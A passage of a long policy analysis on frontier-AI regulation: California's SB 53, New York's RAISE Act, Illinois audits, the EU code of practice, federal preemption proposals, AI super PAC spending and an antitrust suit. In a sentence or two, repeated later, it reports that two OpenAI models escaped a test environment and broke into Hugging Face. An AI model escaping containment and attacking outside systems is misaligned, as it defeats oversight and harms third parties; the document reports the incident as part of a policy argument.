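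Newsom asked a group of experts for recommendations, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The law requires developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no safety standard.

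Legislators made SB 53 milder still before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that they did so "to address opposition concerns", which is unusually direct evidence of influence. They:

- dropped independent audits, which would have begun in 2030,
- raised the revenue threshold from $100m to $500m,
- cut the maximum fine from $10m to $1m,
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm,
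- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections,
- took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

Anthropic was the only leading developer on the list of registered supporters. The registered opponents were trade associations, as in the later disputes over California's clean-car rules. Three of them, the state chamber of commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said they would drop their opposition if legislators made further changes. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before being fined, and they wanted the law to cover risky models whatever the size of the developer, but they got neither change.

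OpenAI did not register a position on the bill, but it did ask for a change. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to Newsom from OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law's provision is much narrower. The state may accept incident reports made under federal rules at least as strict as its own, but the law gives developers no credit for signing the European code.

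Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It said the bill would turn practices that leading developers already followed into legal duties, so that competition could not push them to disclose less. Anthropic did very well on the specific points in its 2024 letter. SB 53 allows 15 days to report most incidents, protects fewer whistleblowers, places no duty on cloud providers and creates no separate regulator. But Anthropic had also warned in that letter that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak safety plans and face little more than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 has only fines of up to $1m, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $500m. Anthropic also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, a power that the amendments had just weakened.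 The associations that opposed the bill got more of what they wanted than Anthropic did on both incentives and updates.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, as O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) records.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul offered to sign it only if legislators replaced most of it with SB 53's wording. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes a near-stalemate in which she treated this as her best offer. The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gained a new office to oversee developers, but lost the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models.

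Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two texts.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly | None | Yearly | None |
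| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training, then 30% | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |

Governor Hochul said in her approval message that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, complained that technology firms and venture capitalists were trying to write their own safety laws. IAPP reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the act.

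Litman observed that each side in copyright talks treats current law as the baseline, which helps explain how this happened. Once California had a law, Hochul could present it as the norm, and the sponsors had to bargain for every addition. The opponents therefore gained in New York what they had won in California, without having to bargain for it again.

### Audits return, and OpenAI asks for more

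Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York had dropped. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires yearly independent audits of large developers from January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald, and only five legislators voted against it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of New York's audits to heavy industry influence, and describes fierce lobbying against the Illinois bill that did not involve the two companies. If so, the opponents of audits won a delay in New York, and that delay keeps less of developers' activity free from audits each time another state adopts the Illinois version.

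OpenAI has changed its position more than any other developer. In July 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until Congress can adopt them as a national standard. In August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing and to meet tougher cybersecurity standards. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because of the 2025 amendments, SB 53 may not require developers to report a break-in that injures nobody.

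*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. It also quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He argues that smaller developers would struggle to afford the extra staff and monitoring, which would protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepts that the safeguards may still be needed. OpenAI itself used the same reasoning about costs in 2025 to argue for lighter state rules. This concern is limited while SB 53's main duties begin at $500m of revenue, but it would grow if legislators lowered that threshold.

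OpenAI gives a different reason for backing some bills it had previously declined to endorse. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company was doing so because of a recent jump in what models could do. He also listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported", which describes its position in 2026 better than its lobbying in 2025.

### Connecticut and Colorado

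Some trade associations opposed AI rules rather than trying to shape them. In Connecticut they opposed SB 5, a 39-section AI law. It covers companion chatbots, hiring software and labels for AI-generated content, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Its only provisions on frontier AI protect whistleblowers.

CCIA opposed Connecticut's AI bill at a hearing in March 2026 and asked Governor Ned Lamont for a veto on 7 May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it later that month. He had threatened to veto earlier AI bills, according to International Business Times UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026), but this one passed by 32 votes to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House. CT Mirror reports that some House Republicans supported it because legislators had dealt with their worries about small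 businesses, so business concerns probably affected the text.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department sued over a broad AI law that Colorado had passed in 2024. The state replaced the law in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new version mainly requires companies to give notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, said it removed many safety and testing duties. Lawsuits may have had more effect than lobbying because a suit threatens a law that has already passed, and the legislature can end that threat by changing the law. The comparison is rough because the two states' laws covered different things and Colorado's had critics within the state.

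### The European code of practice

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The act places duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Because the duties are broad, the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice that shows how to meet them. The process had nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society, and model developers also had their own workshops with the experts.

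The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties took effect. Its three chapters cover documentation, copyright, and safety and security. The copyright chapter includes a commitment to respect websites' requests not to copy their contents. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Its signatories assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and often bring in outside evaluators.

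| Company | Response to the code | Its stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Signed | Common safety standards, in line with their existing practice |
| Google | Signed | Wanted Europeans to have access to its tools, but feared the rules would slow AI in Europe |
| Mistral, of France | Signed | Had also joined other European firms in asking for a two-year pause in the act |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Thought the other parts harmful to innovation |
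| Meta | Refused | Legal uncertainty, and demands that went beyond the act |

Amazon, Microsoft and IBM signed too. Signing is weak evidence of what a company would prefer. Mistral, for example, asked for a delay and, when it didn't get one, took the easiest route to compliance by signing.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Meta still has to comply with the AI Act despite refusing to sign. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies, and the Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories followed it. A company that refuses has to prove compliance in another way and can expect more requests for information. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200bn in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6bn.

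Signing thus makes more difference to the work of showing compliance than to what the rules require. Meta can still argue in court that the act requires less than the code does, and a win would help the signatories too. Signing was also useful outside Europe. Days after announcing that it would sign, OpenAI cited the decision in its letter to Newsom as a reason for California to ask for nothing more.

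### The shrinking demand for a national rule

Companies that could not stop state AI laws hoped Congress would override them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covers what happened next.

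| Date | Proposal | State laws it would displace | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium | Most laws regulating AI | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Executive order by President Trump | Those the Justice Department can defeat in court | In force |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Draft for comment |
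| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers in three areas | Introduced in the House |
| November 2026 | Rewrite of the FRONTIER Act | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Summary published |

The December order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". A president cannot repeal a state law, as EPIC has argued at each step. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC raised the same objection with the Federal Trade Commission, which in July 2026 proposed a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. The states had used a similar argument in the net neutrality cases.

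The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks like California's and, in return, bar states from regulating model development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports fines of up to $1m a day, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30m, compared with $1m for a single violation in California. Safety groups still objected. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling", because states could not respond to new harms. Lehane called it a productive step forward.

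*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act of 23 July as a separate bill drawn from that draft. It would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. States could not add duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but they could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a new version with floor preemption, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

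Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident. Under the July version, a state without a rule could not adopt a 72-hour deadline, but under the November version it could. It would be harder to tell which law is more protective if a state required yearly audits by a firm the developer chooses and the federal law required an audit every two years by a firm the government chooses. The summary doesn't specify who would decide, so a floor could lead to years of litigation, as the word "impair" did in the Telecommunications Act.

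Sponsors wrote these proposals, so the table reflects what sponsors thought Congress would pass as well as what companies wanted. CCIA still argues for one national rule. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600bn through 2035, but $561bn of that is extra tax revenue that assumes faster adoption of AI. Developers don't all want the same thing. Lehane urged Congress in September to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned, and asked the states to keep legislating until then. Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but said in 2025 that it could not wait for Washington to agree.

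By the end of November Trahan and Obernolte had not released the full text of their rewrite, and Congress had passed no law setting safety duties for frontier developers or overriding state laws. This outcome favors companies that wanted no federal duties but hurts those that wanted relief from state laws, because California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have all legislated in the meantime. Preemption has also become less likely now that Democrats have won control of Congress in the November elections (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

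### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

Both sides of the debate over AI rules spent heavily on the 2026 midterms through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a national rule that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25m each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of it goes to elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1m to Public First's super PAC network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

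AI groups spent $79m on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The $250m reported in headlines includes about $170m from the cryptocurrency industry, which had its own super PACs and aims.

Most of the AI money, $50.7m by late October, went into primaries. More than $21m of this went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running. Leading the Future spent more than $8m against him and Public First spent about $15m for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

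In the general election the groups mostly avoided close contests. A week before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to close races. The most Leading the Future spent on a candidate in a competitive race was $4.8m for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost. The AI groups' candidates in safe seats all won, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

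A group can raise its success rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The crypto industry's main super PAC claimed a success rate of roughly 92 percent, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Even a careful count of wins in close races would be a poor measure of influence over AI rules. Candidates may lose for reasons unrelated to AI, and Republicans generally did badly in the 2026 elections. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, which suggests they were as angry about electricity and land as about safety laws. In New York, the candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner favours AI safety rules, so Public First's defeat there may have done little harm to its policy goals.

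The spending's more important effect could be on politicians who were never targeted by an advertisement. A legislator might drop a bill for fear of facing $8m in opposition spending in the next primary, and no election result would show it. The spending could also backfire, since a bill's sponsor can use the industry's hostility to win voters. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. A test of its influence would have to compare how members of Congress whom either network supported or threatened treat the FRONTIER Act in 2027 with how their other colleagues do.

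### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

Some developers have gone further than asking for rules and have said publicly that AI development may need to slow down. On 9 September 2026 Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and for leading developers to start building common standards with or without government support. Nine days later subscribers to AI chatbots sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI). They allege that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

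US antitrust law punishes agreements that restrain trade, and customers would have reason to complain if rivals agreed to release weaker products. But the plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour or speeches. The Supreme Court set that standard in 2007 in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, in which customers alleged that the regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The court dismissed the suit because each company had its own reasons not to enter the others' territories. Each AI developer can likewise argue that it has its own reasons to favour caution, such as avoiding a disaster with its models.

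Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors from antitrust liability when they petition the government together, even if the law they want would reduce competition. Developers therefore face little antitrust risk if they ask Congress to impose a common limit on AI development. They have much less protection if they agree on the same limit privately because Congress has not acted.

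## How far the four industries' experience applies to frontier AI, stakeholder by stakeholder

Record labels, newspapers and taxi operators mostly faced technology that others had built. Frontier AI developers build the technology themselves, and legislators want to regulate them. They therefore have less in common with taxi owners than with Uber, which entered a market before it had permission, or AT&T, which ran a network that other firms needed. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), one of whom feared that developers would adopt "the kind of Uber model" and disrupt their regulators until "they have to legalize us".

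Workers, professions and rights holders are the closer match to taxi owners, record labels and newspapers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the established interests that AI seems likely to threaten.

This reversal gives developers the easier task. No American state set safety duties for frontier developers until California did in September 2025, so a developer that obstructed before then was defending the status quo, which usually wins. An illustrator or call-centre worker who wants protection from AI needs a new rule. Lawyers and doctors are better placed because licensing laws already reserve some work for them.

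### Speed, irreversible harm, national security and public opinion

AI also changes faster than telephones or taxis did. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) describes a political version of Collingridge's dilemma. While policymakers are still learning what harm a technology does, the industry gains the money, jobs and public sympathy that win votes, and it may become strong enough to block the rule policymakers eventually want. If Callander is right, AI's speed gives developers more reason to obstruct rules, because they grow stronger with each year of delay, and gives anyone who wants to restrain them more reason to act early.

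Dickinson also argues from our ignorance about the future, but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks legislators should mostly rely on general laws about fraud, injury and contract, because rules written for one technology go out of date and agencies are slow to revise them. His argument is stronger for harms that courts can compensate than for those they can't.

Napster and Uber mostly harmed competitors, and governments could compensate them for some of the harm, as Australian states did for taxi owners. AI systems can harm people who never chose to use them, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. Under the Hush-A-Phone test, harm to outsiders justifies a restriction.

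Some of this harm may also be permanent. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. One of the five is the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or more specialised chips, but once it is released, anyone can copy the files and run it on a few. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues for preserving the option of restraint, so others might sort the list differently. He counts AI companies' political influence among the four reversible problems, a more hopeful view than Callander's.

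The risk of irreversible harm gives a developer reason to engage early with rule-making, even if it cares only about its profits. If a catastrophe happened while the developer was delaying a rule, the later rule could be far too expensive for the delay to have been profitable. But a developer that doubts the risk will ignore this cost.

Both sides can invoke national security, so it favours neither stance. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* reports that executives at the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024 presented light regulation as the American approach, and that one warned senators against adopting China's. Wei and colleagues' interviewees heard similar arguments about an arms race. Yet a government that sees a model as a security matter may want to control it directly. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft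 that would grant that power.

Public opinion gives developers a reason to engage early. Uber could turn its passengers against a city council, but AI developers face voters who have rejected nearly every data centre put to a local ballot. City Journal, which favours self-regulation, considers the political momentum for new AI rules "likely unstoppable". It also cites an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans did not know which party had the better plan for AI, so developers can't safely rely on one party to protect them.

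### What each group can infer

Support for an inference is strong when several episodes point the same way and the same mechanism operates in AI. It is weak when it rests on one episode, or on a comparison that has a good rival explanation. A resemblance alone is only an analogy.

Frontier developers that block federal rules should expect states to write their own, as broadband providers found. The evidence for this lesson is strong because states have already written rules for AI. Congress can still override the states, but the terms have become less attractive to developers. The moratorium that failed in 2025 imposed no safety duties, whereas the draft Stan describes would combine preemption with a duty of care and the power to block models.

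Developers also have reason to help write technical standards when a government invites them. AT&T declined such an invitation after the Carterfone decision and had to accept a registration programme anyway. This is weak evidence, since AT&T kept earning money during the delay and might have faced an antitrust suit even if it had cooperated. The four industries' experience also doesn't show that obstruction is unprofitable. Uber, for example, ignored California's rules and got lighter ones.

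Smaller developers, and open-weight developers that publish their models for anyone to download, should ask for legal protection for a general activity rather than a named technique. In the 1998 copyright law, the general safe harbours helped later companies such as YouTube, while the narrow exceptions did little for newcomers. This evidence is weak because both examples come from one statute.

The tobacco law of 2009 suited the market leader, so small AI developers may also have reason to fear bills that the largest companies endorse. For now this is only an analogy. The American state laws apply their main duties to developers with large revenues, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that worries about regulatory barriers made little sense when a single training run costs billions. Callander describes a less obvious danger, that newcomers will copy the leaders' technical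 approach so that the leaders can't lobby for standards that exclude newcomers.

Workers in jobs that already require a licensed human should defend that requirement before an AI service has customers. German taxi operators and the opponents of driverless cars in New York both succeeded this way, which is strong evidence that such a rule can be kept. Keeping it does not guarantee workers' income, however, as Berlin's shrinking taxi fleet shows. Professions may find their rules even harder to enforce, because a licensing law can stop a company from selling legal services more easily than it can stop someone from asking a chatbot about a lease.

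Most office workers have no such requirement to defend. Their best opportunity may be to trade their consent for rights while a company still needs permission, as drivers' groups are trying to do in Washington, D.C. The evidence for this is weak because the D.C. bill has not passed, and few employers need permission to adopt AI. The June 2026 federal draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) had sections on layoff disclosures, job forecasts for "AI-sensitive occupations" and a study of adjustment assistance, which mainly concern information. Unions were among the draft's critics, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

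For rights holders, the power to refuse has been worth more than a claim to payment. Record labels, which could refuse Spotify, got better terms than music publishers, which could not, and German newspapers' claim on Google was worth little without a regulator to enforce it. The evidence for this lesson is strong, but its usefulness for AI depends on whether the courts decide that training requires permission. Bertelsmann's losses on Napster and the German publishers' surrender to Google suggest that rights holders should also avoid signing one at a time. The evidence for that is weak, since Warner has so far settled with Suno without a similar penalty.

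Safety researchers and civil society groups resemble the internet users who had no representative in the 1998 copyright talks. They need an ally with a financial stake in protecting them, or a place in the talks before drafting begins. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees called the period before drafting potentially the most important, which fits Yackee's findings on transport rules. Industry has a large lead at that stage. It employed 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held that year. The evidence for these needs is weak, because it comes from copyright and transport and the outcomes had other causes.

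Legislators should write the test for coverage precisely enough for courts to apply. The vague word "impair" in the 1996 telecommunications law led to litigation. They should also enforce existing law while they debate new law. California tolerated unlicensed drivers, which largely settled the matter before the state issued its rules. Strong evidence supports both recommendations. Callander adds that Congress could choose an agency early, before companies can seek out a friendly one.

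### The objection that engagement leads to capture

If developers follow the advice to engage early, the result may be regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if industry has influenced it and it goes against the public interest. In the 17 interviews they held in January and February 2024, agenda-setting came up in 15 as a way industry influences AI policy, advocacy in 13, and influence through academia in 10.

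Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that shut out competitors, and only three discussed the latter. One suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law, because rivals would have to match them and the leaders would face no extra cost. California's SB 53 fits this description, although Anthropic may also be right that such a law protects existing practices from competitive pressure. The sample was small, and the interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier safety law.

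The Senate hearings show agenda-setting. Sam Altman told senators that OpenAI hoped to help cure cancer one day but that its current systems could not. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. This is good evidence of influence on how senators spoke but much weaker evidence of influence on law.

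Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of capture. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation", and violations or contested readings of existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The count measures how often the articles reported a tactic, not how often it worked.

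The main reply is that regulators need what developers know, as the FCC needed the telephone companies' standards. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Still, an open call for comments may not bring out the most useful knowledge. In the comments on AI that Tran and colleagues studied, 64 percent of businesses' citations of their own research were to papers that had not passed peer review, compared with 39 percent for universities. Such papers are normal in AI research, but an agency has to check them itself.

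Companies also keep risk information to themselves when it could damage them. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* describes a federal programme for sharing information about cyber threats that many companies joined, though few shared anything useful. Aviation has a better system, in which companies send incident reports to Mitre, a government-funded research organisation that circulates them anonymously. A similar system for AI could collect reports of near misses, but legislators would still need to make reporting of serious incidents compulsory.

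Wei and colleagues propose more technical staff in government, independent funding for researchers and auditors, and stricter limits on moving between government and industry jobs. Most of their interviewees doubted that disclosure rules would be enough. Birhane and colleagues look to tobacco control, where campaigners have sought binding rules on contact between officials and companies. Callander suggests keeping the richest AI firms separate from those with the most jobs and public sympathy, so that no company combines all the sources of political power. That would be a drastic intervention with an uncertain benefit, and AI companies already disagree with one another over bills.

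The telephone disputes are a reason to give regulators the capacity to check what companies tell them. The FCC could analyse AT&T's data for itself, so it could use the telephone companies' standards without accepting their conclusion that only they could supply the equipment.

### Defining a covered model so that the definition lasts

Every law on frontier AI has to say which models it covers. The 1992 home-recording law's definition of a recorder left out computers, which shows how badly outdated a definition can become. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no agreed definition of frontier AI. Some definitions are based on the computation used in training, others compare a model with competing models, and others combine the two.

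Legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which developers a law covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes such a threshold as a simple decision rule, under which anyone above a value such as 10^26 operations faces more scrutiny. The great advantage of this rule is that a developer can work out in advance whether the law will apply.

The threshold weakens as developers learn to train more efficiently. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^26 operations today. At the slowest rate, it would take about 1.3 × 10^26 next year and 4.4 × 10^25 the year after, less than half the threshold. At the fastest rate, it would take under 10^25 within a year.

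Developers can also avoid training-compute thresholds. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques for building a frontier model below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. It finds that every existing regime uses training compute to decide when duties apply, and none uses the compute needed to run a model.

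*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a score that adds the logarithms of the operations used in training and the operations used per answer, each with a weight. If the weights are 0.8 for training and 0.2 for running, a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^16 per answer scores 0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 16 = 24. A model trained with about 3 × 10^25 operations that uses 10^18 per answer also scores about 24, although it is below the training threshold. The score can therefore cover models that a training threshold misses, but the same model would move in and out of coverage as customers changed how long they let it run.

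A relative definition avoids fixed numbers and keeps up with the technology automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for example, covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. But a dangerous model does not become safe because others have overtaken it, and a developer can't be sure whether its models are covered without knowing its rivals' results. The paper accepts that a single time limit has problems and that its focus on general ability is a limitation.

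A more durable approach would presume that a model is covered if its training compute exceeds a threshold, as the EU's AI Act does. An agency could exempt a model above the threshold if its developer showed that it posed little risk. The agency could also designate a model below the threshold if it matched covered models on published tests of dangerous abilities.

| Model | Compute above 10^26 | Within a year of the best | Presumption plus designation |
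|---|---|---|---|
| The best general model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A smaller model trained on its answers, with 4 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered once designated |
| A weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 | Covered | Not covered | Covered until the developer shows low risk |
| The first model two years later, unchanged and still dangerous | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

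The agency would also need to revise the threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, according to a summary from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could increase the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. Raising the compute threshold keeps ordinary models exempt as computing gets cheaper, but it also exempts more models that are efficient and dangerous, so the power to designate matters more with each increase. The law should set a date for each review and keep the existing coverage if the agency misses it, so that developers can't escape the rules by stalling the review.

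Designation depends on official judgement, which invites lawsuits, so the statute would have to name the dangerous abilities and the kind of test. It also comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Developers of open-weight models near the threshold would therefore have to test them before release, and small developers might need public money for that. City Journal would instead leave technical rules to an industry-run body under official supervision, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could revise definitions faster, but the companies would be deciding which of their own models to cover.

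Better drafting alone would not have closed the gap in the 1992 definition, because the computer industry had insisted on it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies put similar pressure on the EU's AI Act, trying to raise the compute threshold and widen the exemption for open-source models. An agency with the power to revise the definition would face that pressure at every review.
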